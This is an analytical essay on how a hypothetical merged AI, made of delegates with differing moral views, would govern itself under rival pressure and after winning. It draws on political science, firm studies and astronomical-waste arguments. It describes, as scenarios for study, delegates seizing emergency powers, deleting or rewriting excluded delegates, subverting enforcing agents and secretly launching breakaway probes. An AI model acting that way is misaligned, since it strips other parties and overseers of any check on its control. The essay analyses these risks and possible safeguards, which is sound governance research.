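k = 10/(1 + s)

| Urgency (s) | Best number of consenting delegates | Total cost | Total cost if all ten must consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 20 | 25 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 100 |
| 4 | 2 | 80 | 400 |

Unanimity leads to only slightly greater losses than the best rule when there is little urgency, but five times the losses when urgency is high. Even delegates that value their vetoes could therefore agree to give them up when they face a dangerous rival.

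The delegates might not have to go that far, because the last few vetoes probably add the most bargaining. In another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock explain that when a group needs unanimity, each member can demand most of the gains in return for consent. If the group can do without a few members, it can ignore a stubborn one and turn to someone else. Their example is a zoning rule that lets a fifth of the property owners in an area block an exception. A developer then needs the consent of four fifths, which is much easier to get than everyone's. An owner who has been offered compensation will hesitate to hold out, because too few neighbors might join the protest. The invented formula leaves out this effect. Under that formula, agreement among eight delegates takes only 36% less bargaining than agreement among ten, but the real saving could be much larger.

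Urgency also doesn't justify the same rule for every decision. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to insist on near-unanimity where a group could take away their basic rights or property, and to accept looser rules elsewhere. In the example with ten delegates, suppose being overruled about the distribution of seats does 16 times as much harm as being overruled about an ordinary matter. The best number of consenting delegates for a decision about seats is then 160/(16 + s). With s at 4, that is eight, compared with two for an ordinary decision. A threat that makes delay and being overruled worse by the same factor wouldn't change the best rule. This might happen with irreversible decisions, such as which ships to send into space.

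If any two of the ten delegates can act together, all ten can still take part. But ten delegates can form 45 pairs, and each pair could start projects at the expense of the other eight. Buchanan and Tullock point out that an ordinary taxpayer would be better off with a single road commissioner than with a rule that let anyone order road repairs. Delegates under extreme pressure might likewise prefer to put one or two of them in charge. That would exclude the others, and the delegates would have to agree on whom to trust.

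Buchanan and Tullock argue that groups whose members have very different values should decide fewer things together, because they have more trouble agreeing and their members have more to fear from being overruled. The three-view AI could follow this advice by giving each delegate some computing power to use as it likes. The delegates would no longer have to negotiate over that share, and each would keep its independence. But they couldn't divide everything this way, because a rival that attacks one of them may threaten them all.

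Buchanan and Tullock assume that people choose rules without knowing whether they will usually be on the winning side. They say their theory has little relevance to a society with permanent coalitions if one clearly dominates. Delegates at the time of the merger might be uncertain enough for the theory to apply, but in the middle of a contest they would know much more about who would benefit from a change.

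The delegates might still agree to put one of them in charge, but some would agree more readily than others. Suppose the three-view AI has a 50% chance of victory with shared control and a 70% chance if a single delegate takes over. As in earlier examples, victory with shared control is worth 100 points to each delegate, and defeat is worth 0, 40 or 90, depending on the delegate. A delegate should give up its share of control only if it would still value victory under another delegate's control highly enough.

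| Delegate | Value of defeat | Value with shared control | What victory under another delegate must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | 50 | 71 |
| Critical-level | 40 | 70 | 83 |
| Person-affecting | 90 | 95 | 97 |

The total-view delegate would accept the worst terms because it has the most to fear from the rival, while the person-affecting delegate would refuse unless it lost almost nothing. So if centralizing required unanimous consent, control would most likely go to the person-affecting delegate. The delegates that gave up control would also need to be assured that the new leader would keep its promises after the danger had passed.

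### When a faction uses the threat

Leaders of states often use a foreign threat to gain power that nobody meant to give them permanently. Gibler (2010), in *Outside-In*, describes a process that can occur in democracies and autocracies alike:

1. A neighboring state threatens the country's territory.
2. Opponents of the government have strong incentives to support the leader until the danger passes.
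3. The leader uses this support to remove veto players.

Gibler, a political scientist, measures centralization by the decline in the number of veto players. He reported on the Monkey Cage, a political science blog, that territorial rivalries reduce the number of checks on the executive by more than 5% a year. At 5% a year, a 14-year rivalry removes about half of them. The army also grows, and Gibler finds that this growth goes with a 20–30% increase in government repression in the three years after a territorial dispute. Once the leader controls a large army, few people can challenge further centralization.

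The kind of threat matters. Land armies near a border frighten ordinary people and give a government reason to keep large forces at home. A dispute over remote islands usually does neither, so Gibler did not expect the 2012 quarrel over the Senkaku Islands to change the political systems of China or Japan. Similarly, a merged AI might keep its decision rules if a rival took some of its customers, but change them if the rival could destroy its data centers.

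In *Territorial threats and domestic institutions*, Gibler (2012) stresses that centralization is gradual. A single crisis silences the opposition for a while, but a long series of them keeps it weak enough for the leader to make new powers permanent. Centralization can also begin before any fighting, because states prepare when a neighbor enlarges its army or claims their land. *The Territorial Peace*, also by Gibler, argues that studies of wars alone miss much of it for this reason.

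The same process may destroy democracies. In *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, Karreth, Tir and Gibler (2022) estimated how much neighbors threatened the territory of every democracy with a contiguous neighbor from 1946 to 2016. Democracies under greater threat reverted to non-democratic rule more often, even after Karreth and colleagues accounted for other common causes. This is better evidence for centralization under pressure than a count of surviving states, because it follows democracies that changed their form of government.

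It is still uncertain whether territorial threats cause centralized power or result from it. Autocrats may start more territorial disputes, or leave more of them unresolved, so threats and centralized power would occur together even if threats had no effect. However, democracies were no more likely than other states to settle their borders between 1919 and 2001, which counts against this explanation. Even if threats do promote centralization, they don't always produce it. India has remained a democracy through repeated wars with Pakistan and one with China, though Gibler calls it a rare exception.

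In a merged AI, the faction most likely to follow this path would be one that controlled the weapons or commanded the agents that use them. Unlike elected politicians, delegates would have no frightened voters to satisfy, and they could read a proposal for emergency powers, including the code that would carry it out, before they agreed. They would also know how such powers had turned out in many states. But a delegate that saw the risk of a takeover might still vote for emergency powers if it thought the AI would otherwise lose to a rival.

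Threats can also force a leader to share power. Between the 13th and 16th centuries, most major states in Western Europe developed parliaments that could veto special taxes, often because weak monarchs needed money for wars. Many of these parliaments later lost their power as wars became more expensive and standing armies let rulers take money by force.

One explanation for the difference is that some taxpayers could refuse to pay more easily than others. Landowners couldn't move their land, so when an invasion was likely they had to pay for defense whether or not the ruler gave them a parliament. Merchants could hide their wealth or take it elsewhere, which gave them more bargaining power. But if the danger was too great, they might leave even if the ruler offered them a parliament. A parliament was therefore most likely when the ruler needed money badly but those who had it could still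 credibly refuse.

A delegate that has handed over all its computers will suffer if the AI loses, and it has nothing left to withhold. If it keeps control of something the others need, such as a chip factory, it can demand a continued say in return. That control protects the delegate against a takeover, but also lets it delay the AI's defense.

### When a threat divides the delegates

Gibler's account assumes that opponents of the government fear the foreign enemy more than they dislike the leader. If they don't, a threat may split the country. Galindo-Silva (2020) notes in *External Threats, Political Turnover and Fiscal Capacity* that 62% of the countries that had a dispute with another state between 1946 and 2000 also had a civil war. More than 67% of civil wars occurred within two years of such a dispute. Some overlap is unsurprising because these disputes include displays of force. For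 wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year, the figure falls to about 12%.

Galindo-Silva models an opposition that decides whether to start a civil war while a foreign power threatens the country. A civil war gives the opposition a chance to take power but also makes a foreign victory more likely. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a foreign attack is certain, and the opposition would get 100 units if it took power, 50 if the government survived, and F under foreign rule.

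| Outcome | Chance if the opposition supports the government | Chance if it starts a civil war |
|---|---|---|
| The government survives | 80% | 40% |
| The opposition takes power | 0% | 10% |
| The foreign power wins | 20% | 50% |

The opposition can expect 40 + 0.2F if it supports the government and 30 + 0.5F if it starts a civil war, so civil war is the better choice if F is more than about 33. The opposition will help defend the country if it expects to do badly under foreign rule, and will revolt if it expects fairly good treatment.

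In the three-view AI, the person-affecting delegate would be the most likely to turn against the others, because defeat is least bad by its values. The rival wouldn't have to win it over completely, since the AI would be weaker even if that delegate only stopped helping with defense.

Sharing resources fairly makes a revolt less attractive. In the example, a government that survives keeps 100 units and gives the opposition 50. If each side received 75 regardless of who was in power, the opposition would revolt only if F were more than 75. In Galindo-Silva's model, the opposition never starts a civil war when institutions guarantee equal shares, but always starts one when they guarantee it nothing. This gives a merged AI a reason not to centralize in response to a threat, since taking away a delegate's share may create a second enemy.

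Mexico reacted to foreign threats in both ways within twenty years. When Spanish troops invaded in July 1829, the country's factions stopped fighting for a while. Congress granted President Vicente Guerrero the extraordinary powers he requested, and in September he introduced independent Mexico's first national income tax.

Mexicans remained divided during the war with the United States from 1846 to 1848. General Paredes, who commanded the reserve army, marched on Mexico City to take power instead of going to the border. In February 1847, National Guard units with different political loyalties began fighting each other in the capital, which made it easier for American troops to invade central Mexico. The government needed money but didn't introduce a new general tax. Distrust over its past misuse of funds was so great that Congress allowed it to take only Catholic Church property.

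The long-term effect of threats on civil war is disputed. In *External Threats, State Capacity, and Civil War*, Gibler and Miller argue that states which have endured serious threats to their territory are less likely to have civil wars later, because they develop stronger armies and a shared national identity. This is compatible with Galindo-Silva's account if threats are most divisive when a state is new. A merged AI would also be new, and its delegates might have no shared identity.

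### Why firms under pressure delegate more

Evidence from business seems to contradict the idea that competition leads to centralization. In the paper *Does product market competition lead firms to decentralize?*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2010) studied almost 4,000 manufacturing firms in 12 countries in Europe, North America and Asia. Most were of medium size, with a median of 270 employees. Interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked how much they could decide without their head office:

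- how much they could invest without permission
- whether they could hire a permanent worker
- whether they could introduce a new product
- how much control they had over sales and marketing

The managers didn't know that the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers didn't know how well the firms were doing. Bloom and colleagues then compared the scores with three measures of competition: imports in the firm's industry, the industry's profit margins, and the number of competitors the manager reported. By all three measures, firms that faced more competition gave plant managers more authority. Firms with at least five competitors scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher on decentralization than firms with none, which is roughly the difference between a typical firm in Germany and one in the United States.

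These results are correlations, and Bloom and colleagues note that in theory competition could lead firms either to decentralize or to centralize. Competition makes delay more costly, so the knowledge of people on the spot becomes more valuable. The risk of bankruptcy may also bring managers' interests closer to the firm's. But a head office with many competitors can learn by watching them, and may then rely less on its own managers' knowledge.

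The Great Recession of 2008–09 led to conflicting advice about whether firms should centralize, even from a single adviser. *Turbulence and Decentralization in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2016) quotes in a footnote the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, recommending in June 2009 that firms centralize their decisions. Two months later, the company wrote that success did not come from centralization.

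In *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (2021), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues compared the two views using data from ten countries and a separate set of American plants. They measured how much authority plant managers had before the recession, so the recession could not have affected the measurement. In the sectors that the recession hit hardest, firms that had delegated more did better than centralized ones. The researchers judged the severity of the shock by the fall in exports and by how durable an industry's products were, because people can put off buying a car more easily than food.

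The likely reason is that markets were changing quickly. During a recession, firms drop many products and introduce new ones, and a plant manager may notice what customers want before the head office does. In the 2016 draft, delegation gave no significant protection in industries that had a severe downturn but no increase in product turnover. In a 2017 version, Aghion and colleagues estimated that differences in how firms were organized accounted for about 15% of the differences in countries' economic growth after the crisis. They also acknowledge that delegation is a poor choice in many environments.

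However, the plant managers in these studies could only decide how to pursue the firm's goal. They could hire a worker or change a product, but couldn't decide that the plant should pursue some purpose other than making money for the firm's owners. Managers have interests of their own, but firms treat these as a problem to control. A pluralist merged AI, by contrast, gives its delegates a say over what the system is for.

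This difference matters in the theory that Bloom and colleagues describe. In one of the models they discuss, a head office delegates more when a manager knows things it doesn't and when the manager's incentives are closer to its own. If competition increases delegation partly by aligning those incentives, then by the same reasoning, the head office would delegate less to someone with a different goal. The three-view AI might trust an agent to repair a factory on its own, but the total-view delegate would be less willing to let the person-affecting delegate decide what the factory makes.

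The studies therefore support letting local agents act under standing instructions, but a rival with one fixed goal could do that just as easily. Neither study compared firms whose owners agreed about their purpose with firms whose owners didn't. That comparison would be closer to the choice between a pluralist AI and its rival.

States and firms may be responding to pressure in compatible ways. A government under threat can remove veto players and still let officers in the field make more decisions. Likewise, a merged AI could give its agents more freedom while letting fewer delegates decide what those agents should aim for. Such a system might look more decentralized from outside even though it had become less pluralist.

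### Does authority return after the threat?

Gibler doubts that shared control returns after each crisis, so the drawbacks of centralizing may not be temporary. He writes that leaders remove veto players so that they can act more freely in a crisis, and that this power "tends not to go away." Particular measures can end quickly. Mexico's government, for example, reversed its income tax after two years. But the power to impose such measures may last longer.

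Centralized authority is sometimes dispersed again when a threat ends completely. In *Settled Borders and Regime Type*, Gibler and Tir (2010) connect transitions to democracy with peaceful transfers of territory between neighbors. They acknowledge that earlier research had generally failed to show that peace leads to democracy, but suspect that this research confused an absence of fighting with a more secure peace. In *Rethinking Kantian Peace*, Tir and Gibler describe that more secure peace as the trust and cooperation that follow when both states accept a border. They argue that removing the threat leads states to reduce their armies and become more democratic. In *Territorial Peace and Democratic Clustering*, Gibler and Tir use the same idea to explain why democracies tend to appear near one another, since settling a border makes both neighbors safer.

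By this reasoning, a truce between a merged AI and its rival would not be enough to restore shared control, because whoever held emergency powers could still use the danger of another attack as an excuse to keep them. A settlement that both AIs could verify would remove that excuse, but might be much harder to reach.

States that do return to shared power may take a long time or need outside help. Many European parliaments that declined after the 16th century did not gain firm control over taxes and spending until the 19th. The United States dismantled the Japanese emperor's institutions of control and ended the military's influence over politics after defeating Japan in 1945. An AI that was winning its contest would have no occupying power to dismantle its central control.

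States also have features that make restoration possible. The groups a ruler excludes usually still exist, and they remember the rights they had. The ruler needs their cooperation because they pay taxes and serve in the army. Rulers also grow old and die, which gives their opponents another chance.

An AI that can rewrite itself might have none of these features. The faction in control could delete an excluded delegate, give its computers to others and change the system's agents so that none of them wanted the delegate back. It would have reason to, because restoring the other delegates would put its aims at risk. The faction could also keep running indefinitely, so the excluded delegates couldn't wait for a successor.

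Less deliberate changes could have the same effect. Suppose the three-view AI stops consulting its critical-level delegate for a year to save time. It keeps the delegate but upgrades itself many times, designing each upgrade for the other two views. By the end of the year, the delegate might be unable to understand the system's plans or negotiate with the others as an equal. Restoring its 20% of the seats would not restore its influence unless the AI also upgraded the delegate without changing its values.

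The AI's ability to rewrite itself could also make its promises more reliable than a human ruler's. Before giving anyone emergency powers, the delegates could program the agents to stop obeying the emergency leader after 30 days unless eight of ten delegates voted for an extension. Agents whose code the delegates had inspected would be less likely than a human army to stay loyal to a leader who ignored the deadline.

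A fixed date is safer than a rule that returns power when the danger ends, because such a rule gives the leader a reason to exaggerate the danger or even prolong it. But a date doesn't help much in a long contest. If the rival were still a serious threat after 30 days, the delegates would have the same reasons to extend the powers as they had to grant them. After ten years of extensions, the emergency leader might have designed nearly every part of the system, including the agents meant to enforce the deadline.

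The delegates could therefore keep some decisions outside any emergency powers, requiring unanimous consent to delete a delegate, change its values or alter the agents that enforce the rules. This should barely slow the AI's response to a rival, since an attack would rarely require it to delete one of its own delegates within the hour. Upgrades to the enforcing agents are harder to keep outside emergency powers, because a rival could exploit outdated agents. A faction that wanted to remove the unanimity requirement would have its best opportunity when an upgrade was urgent and the other delegates had no time to inspect it.

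## Does the cost matter once no rival is left?

If the pluralist merged AI outlasts its rivals and still has all its delegates, it is a singleton, and nothing nearby can take advantage of its slowness. During the contest, a negotiation share of 5% would have left it half the size of an otherwise equal rival after 20 doublings of steady growth. Now it loses only the resources that disappear while its delegates negotiate, which are a tiny share of what it could eventually use.

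### What a year of delay loses

The loss from delay is enormous in absolute terms. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and has about 10 trillion stars. If a civilization used the stars' energy to simulate human minds, each second of delay would lose about 10^29 potential lives. If it settled only biological humans, about 10 billion around each star, each second would still lose more than 10 trillion.

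Despite these numbers, Bostrom concluded that preventing catastrophe matters more than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a few decades of delay remove very little of the total, whereas a catastrophe that ended civilization would remove all of it. For someone who wants as many good lives as possible, cutting the chance of such a catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

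Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, derived the yearly loss from the accelerating expansion of space, which eventually carries distant galaxies away too fast for anything from Earth to catch them. The affectable universe, Ord's term for the region that a signal sent now could still reach, contains about 20 billion galaxies. Its radius is 16.5 billion light-years and shrinks by about one light-year a year. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the region loses about one part in 5 billion of its volume each year, or roughly three galaxies.

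| Time spent deliberating | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | 3 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 5 million | 3,000 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 | 3 million |

The shares are nearly the same at any ship speed from 2% of the speed of light upward. They depend on the assumption that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, which is standard but not settled. Christiano has guessed a higher loss, about a billionth of the future's value per year. Even at that rate, a thousand-year debate would lose only about a millionth of that value.

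By Ord's figure, the debate is worth holding if it improves the outcome by more than one part in 5 million. Delegates that thought a thousand times as fast as humans would do a million human years of thinking during it.

A growth penalty does much less harm without a rival. A singleton grows toward a physical limit, so slower growth only delays when it gets there. Suppose an AI that never negotiated would need 1,000 years to prepare for settling other galaxies. With a negotiation share of 72%, the merged AI would need about 3,600 years, and it would lose about one in 2 million of the reachable galaxies because of the extra 2,600 years.

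Stopping to negotiate on the way would be worse. The volume that ships can reach depends on the cube of their average speed. Ships that paused for 1,000 years after every million years of flight would be 0.1% slower and would reach about 0.3% less volume, the same loss as starting 15 million years late. The delegates could avoid most of this loss by negotiating before departure or during the flight.

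The larger danger is that something goes wrong during the wait. Suppose each year of deliberation carries a one-in-a-million chance that a delegate seizes control or a fault ruins the system. The total risk is then 0.1% over 1,000 years and 63% over a million. Each year's risk is 5,000 times the yearly loss of galaxies, so how long the delegates can reasonably deliberate depends mostly on how stable the system is during that time.

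### Delegates that can't wait

The person-affecting delegate would object to these calculations because it doesn't care how many galaxies could be filled with new people. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of those alive. As a share of what the delegate cares about, this yearly loss is about 35 million times the total view's. After a century of debate, nearly everyone the delegate wanted to help would be dead.

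Bostrom considered how someone with person-affecting values should weigh speed against safety. If people alive today will never benefit from the resources of space, extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each of them, a disaster on the scale of poverty or disease. But if medicine has even a 1% chance of keeping them alive to enjoy those resources, perhaps for billions of years, they may gain a great deal from speed. They must then balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe.

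A delegate that discounts the future would also object. If it valued each year 1% less than the year before, a delay of 69 years would halve the value of everything that followed, and a delay of 1,000 years would remove more than 99.99% of it.

Impatience would weaken a delegate's bargaining position. Against a rival, the person-affecting delegate could hold out longest because defeat was least bad for it. Once the rival is gone, the total-view delegate can wait almost indefinitely. In Rubinstein's model, if each round of bargaining takes a year and each delegate discounts by its yearly loss, the total-view delegate gets nearly the whole prize. Unlimited time to negotiate can therefore favor one value system as strongly as a deadline would.

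The merged AI could avoid this by dealing with the urgent matters first. Curing diseases and slowing aging would use very little of a singleton's resources, so the other delegates would lose almost nothing by agreeing. The person-affecting delegate could then wait much longer. The delegate that discounts the future could trade its votes on distant galaxies for more resources now, which would suit a patient delegate too.

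### Is the system really alone?

Ord's estimate of the yearly loss depends on nobody else getting to the galaxies first. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that others probably will. They call a civilization "grabby" if it expands quickly, visibly changes the space it controls, prevents civilizations like humanity from arising there and lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it.

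Their argument starts from how early humanity seems to have appeared. Suppose life has to pass n very unlikely steps to produce a civilization. The chance that it passes them all within a time T is proportional to

T^n

With six steps, the researchers' middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilization. Many stars will far outlast the Sun, so most civilizations should appear long after today. Grabby civilizations would explain why humanity arrived early, because once they fill the universe, no empty space is left for new civilizations to arise in.

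Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Astronomers might not have seen them. If a civilization expands at more than about three quarters of the speed of light, it arrives soon after the first light from its territory, so few observers see it beforehand.

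Competition for galaxies makes delay only slightly more harmful. Suppose civilizations arise about D light-years apart, expand at a fraction f of the speed of light, and keep whatever they reach first. A civilization that delays by a year then loses about 3f/D of what it would have had. If D is a billion light-years and f is close to 1, the loss is one part in 330 million, about 15 times Ord's figure. A civilization that deliberated for a million years would lose about 0.3%.

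The evidence for grabby aliens is indirect. Hanson and colleagues fitted a simple model to humanity's date of arrival, the history of life on Earth and the absence of visible aliens. In their account, humanity has to live in a region that the expanding civilizations haven't reached. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) objects that the account is in tension with the cosmological principle, which assumes that the universe is much the same everywhere on the largest scales.

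If aliens will fill the rest of space anyway, less depends on what the merged AI decides. *What Is At Stake?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that what matters then is how humanity's descendants change the mix of civilizations. The post allows perhaps a billion years to prepare for meeting aliens. A merged AI could settle its values well before then, but it would still need to be able to respond quickly at the meeting.

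A merged AI that responds slowly to an invader might still avoid conquest. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, assumes that nobody can profitably take resources that someone else has claimed, because the owner can destroy them before the invader arrives. But this wouldn't deter an invader that wanted the owner gone for reasons other than its resources.

The merged AI may also be unable to find out whether it is alone. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) discusses civilizations that spread across many galaxies and notes that looking for them means guessing about technology at the limits of known physics. A smaller presence could be harder to notice. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) calculates that sending a 10-kilogram probe at 1% of the speed of light would take only about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, so a civilization could spread through its part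 of the galaxy without building anything large and visible. Ivliev takes the absence of any known probe as a sign that no old civilization of this kind arose within reach. This argument is speculative, and a search could miss the faint traces such a civilization would leave.

This uncertainty affects politics inside the merged AI. A leader who held emergency powers against a known rival would have to justify keeping them after the rival's defeat. If the powers were meant to guard against aliens, the leader would always have an excuse to keep them, because nobody could rule aliens out.

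### When a faction leaves

A rival could also come from within the merged AI. Suppose the critical-level delegate, which brought 20% of the resources to the merger, expects to lose every important vote. With no external enemy, it has less reason to stay, and it could take what it controls and leave for another star.

Sandberg analyzed races between two groups that start from the same place. If each can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources wins, because it can send the same number of probes to the same targets at higher speed. If the weaker group sends fewer but faster probes, the stronger can copy it. So the other delegates could normally overtake a breakaway, as long as they noticed it in time and didn't spend too long discussing how to respond.

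The weaker group's best chance is to surprise the stronger one. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends probes to a target 200 light-years away at 83% of the speed of light, and they arrive after 240 years. The weaker group's probes can reach only 55% of the speed of light and would take 361 years. But if the weaker group first settles nearby stars and uses their resources to launch faster probes, it can arrive after 214 years. Sandberg says the stronger group makes a major mistake by not claiming the nearby stars itself.

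A faction that got far enough away might be impossible to bring back. Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015), in *Outrunning the law*, conclude that competing groups in deep space will most likely either flee at a large fraction of the speed of light or expand in all directions to claim as much as they can. Because space is expanding, a group with enough of a head start can settle somewhere its pursuers can never reach.

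An early start isn't always an advantage, however. Suppose a ship leaves now for a galaxy a billion light-years away, traveling at 50% of the speed of light. A second ship traveling at 50.01% would arrive first even if it left 390,000 years later. Sandberg concludes that rational competitors may wait until their technology stops improving, although this leaves the weaker side with a reason to launch early and in secret. The merged AI could therefore keep deliberating while it improved its ships, if it watched for unauthorized launches.

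### Deciding together across great distances

Once a singleton spreads out, it can't consult all its parts quickly, because no message can travel faster than light. The table shows how long four exchanges of messages would take, and what share of the reachable galaxies would be lost if all further expansion waited for the result.

| Distance between delegates | Time for four exchanges | Share lost |
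|---|---|---|
| Earth to the nearest star | 34 years | 1 in 150 million |
| Across the Milky Way | 800,000 years | 1 in 6,000 |
| The Milky Way to the Virgo Cluster | 400 million years | about 8% |

Negotiation therefore takes little time while the delegates are close together, but a very long time after they have settled distant galaxies. A set of delegates at each location could make local decisions without waiting for the others, but the sets might reach different conclusions. If each held a conference on the value of creating new people, one galaxy could fill with simulations while its neighbor stayed empty.

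A singleton with one fixed goal would have an advantage here, because its distant copies could usually predict what the others wanted without asking. They would still have to keep their goal from changing over billions of years, and Ord considers such change a risk for any civilization on this scale. He suggests that a civilization whose values drift far enough may be better described as a new one.

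Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years, each group of galaxies will be permanently cut off from every other. Before then, nearby groups could exchange hundreds of messages, so a merged AI could settle some questions jointly. Ord expects most computation to happen, and most lives to be lived, after contact ends. Many decisions about how to use resources could therefore stay open for a very long time, but the AI would have to settle any rules meant to bind every galaxy before contact ends.

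Sandberg warns that if a civilization spreads before it has good ground rules, distant groups may waste resources in conflicts that nobody can stop. A delay before departure thus matters less than any later delay, and could prevent more waste.

Local autonomy doesn't guarantee that every value system keeps a say. *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny* argues that great distances encourage isolation and self-sufficiency in space settlements, and that these conditions favor tyranny. The essay is about human communities, but one delegate could take over a distant galaxy in the same way, and the others might not learn of it for millions of years. But isolation would also keep the takeover from spreading.

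### What rivals were good for

Christiano wants to separate deliberation from competition but finds it a little frightening to lose competition as a check on bad reasoning. He gives the example of a community whose members reason so badly that they constantly make factual mistakes and reach insane conclusions about how to use their resources. Normally, groups with more accurate beliefs would outcompete it. But if its AIs protect its wealth, the community can keep its share and spend it on projects that nobody really likes.

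Dai is more pessimistic and argues that beliefs partly serve as signals to other people, like clothes, so standards of reasoning can drift like fashions. Some groups happened to adopt standards that worked well, and these spread because the groups conquered others or became richer. Without competition, the drift would continue with nothing to correct it.

Christiano guessed that competition might prevent half of the 10% loss he expected from avoidable failures of deliberation. That would make competition worth 5% of the future, the same share that 250 million years of delay would lose at Ord's rate. Dai estimated a much higher loss, so would presumably value competition more.

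Competition exposes engineering mistakes better than ethical ones. An AI that misjudges how long its power plants will last falls behind a rival that gets it right, but an AI with a mistaken view about the value of new lives may still win. Without rivals, the merged AI's engineering would therefore suffer more than its ethics, and it would have other ways to test its engineering.

Christiano suggests that careful deliberators could create some of the discipline of competition themselves. They could look for choices that would make them lose to a competitor and ask whether they still endorse those choices. They could also agree to compete in ways that do little harm, as when states compete to be good places to live instead of fighting wars. In a merged AI, delegates could make competing forecasts and publish their track records.

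The Roman historian Sallust, writing in the 40s BC, argued that fear of Carthage had kept the Senate and the people moderate and united. Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC. Without that fear, Sallust thought, the nobles and the people each began to seize whatever they could, and their conflict tore the republic apart.

Something similar could happen to the merged AI because its delegates have more to fight over after the contest ends. While a rival exists, the system reinvests most of its resources in growth, which every delegate supports. Once the rival is gone, the delegates have to settle the disagreement they postponed about what to use those resources for, and they no longer have a common danger to unite them.

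But Rome is weak evidence that peace caused the conflict. The republic still had dangerous enemies after 146 BC, including Germanic peoples who destroyed large Roman armies near the end of the century, yet its internal violence continued. Conquest had also made some Romans extremely rich, and generals came to command soldiers who depended on them for rewards. In his later *Histories*, Sallust himself described bitter struggles between patricians and plebeians long before the fall of Carthage.

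Fear of an external threat did not always unite Rome. According to Roman tradition, plebeians sometimes refused to fight until the patricians gave them more rights. A merged AI could rely instead on an early agreement about how to divide the gains, but only if the agreement survived the contest.

### If the contest has already changed the system

Negotiation hurts a pluralist merged AI most while it still has rivals, but its variety of values is most useful once they are gone. If it centralizes to survive, it gives up that variety just before delays stop mattering much, and may never get it back.

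It is also uncertain whether competition stops influencing values once one system wins. Many writers on AI expect it to stop, since a capable agent could compete first and pursue its own goals later. If they are right, the winner's values at that moment would determine how it uses the universe.

The main objection is that competition would favor agents that are somewhat careless about preserving their values. An agent that is content for any successor to flourish can experiment more freely and spread faster than one that has to check what each new design wants before giving it power. Countries, for example, have often founded colonies that later broke away, and some of those colonies became very influential.

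This pressure would also affect a fixed-objective rival. Like the merged AI, it has to check its successors, so a less careful competitor might displace them both. The reply is that a singleton can forbid such competition, but its parts may still compete for resources, and distant settlements may be hard to control. The argument's proponents consider it plausible (at least 30% likely) that competition will continue indefinitely, but don't claim that it must.

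How the singleton expands could affect how much of its original values it keeps. Sandberg contrasts settlement in many short hops, where each colony launches the next, with launches aimed directly at distant galaxies. Short hops give selection more generations than direct launches do in which to favor colonies that value growth above everything else. But direct launches don't reach as far, because expanding space slows a coasting ship. By Sandberg's figures, a ship that starts at half the speed of light can get 86% farther if it stops every billion years to regain its speed. A merged AI might still choose direct launches, accepting a smaller territory to keep more of its original values.

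Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) roughly estimates that between 10,000 and 1 million people with different values should share power after a rapid advance in AI, assuming that they differ as much as randomly chosen living humans. One reason is that some valuable goals may be rare. In Forethought's model, most people care only about nearby galaxies, so those who want distant ones can get them by giving up little in return. A few people want to use the distant galaxies for the correct values, and a few others have goals that are incompatible with this.

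Suppose one person in 10,000 belongs to each of these two small groups, and they divide the distant galaxies equally among themselves. The expected share that goes to the correct values is then:

| People sharing power | Expected share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 1 million | 50% |

Adding people helps until at least one of them is likely to have the correct values. After that, adding more brings in people with incompatible goals at the same rate as people with the correct values, so the average share stops rising.

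Larger groups can also support projects that everyone values a little. Suppose a unit spent on a shared project is worth a fraction m as much to each delegate as a unit spent on its own favorite project. If N delegates each contribute one unit, each gives up 1 and gains N × m, so the project is worthwhile when N is at least 1/m. Three delegates would support only projects worth at least a third as much to each as its favorite, while a thousand would support projects worth as little as a thousandth as much.

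Diversity may also improve reflection. Forethought points out that a single ruler may hear only from people who depend on the ruler's favor, whereas equals can argue back. It expects most of this benefit to come from increasing the number of powerholders from one to between 10 and 100. Adding more, up to about 10,000, might also contribute rare moral insights that the others would accept once they heard them.

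The main danger in the model is someone who wants to destroy most of what others value and is able to. If one person in a million were like this, a group of 10,000 would have a 1% chance of including one, and a group of a million would have a 63% chance. Forethought thinks it unlikely that one actor could do so much damage alone. It also warns that the model's results depend heavily on guesses and don't account for the unfairness of concentrated power. Overall, the author guesses that the best group size is larger than the model suggests.

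These estimates support keeping many value systems but not giving each one a veto. Forethought's powerholders mostly own separate resources and trade with each other, while the delegates in a merged AI share one system. After the contest, the three-view AI could move toward Forethought's arrangement. The person-affecting delegate could take responsibility for people now alive and resources near Earth, and the other two could divide the distant galaxies. The three delegates would then need to make joint decisions only on matters such as defense, rules for settlers and the treatment of simulated minds.

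Three delegates are far fewer than Forethought recommends, but they could add others once speed no longer mattered. They could also create new delegates to develop moral views that nobody had represented at the merger. If this made the merged AI's eventual use of the universe 1% better and the system remained stable, it would be worth a delay of up to 50 million years.
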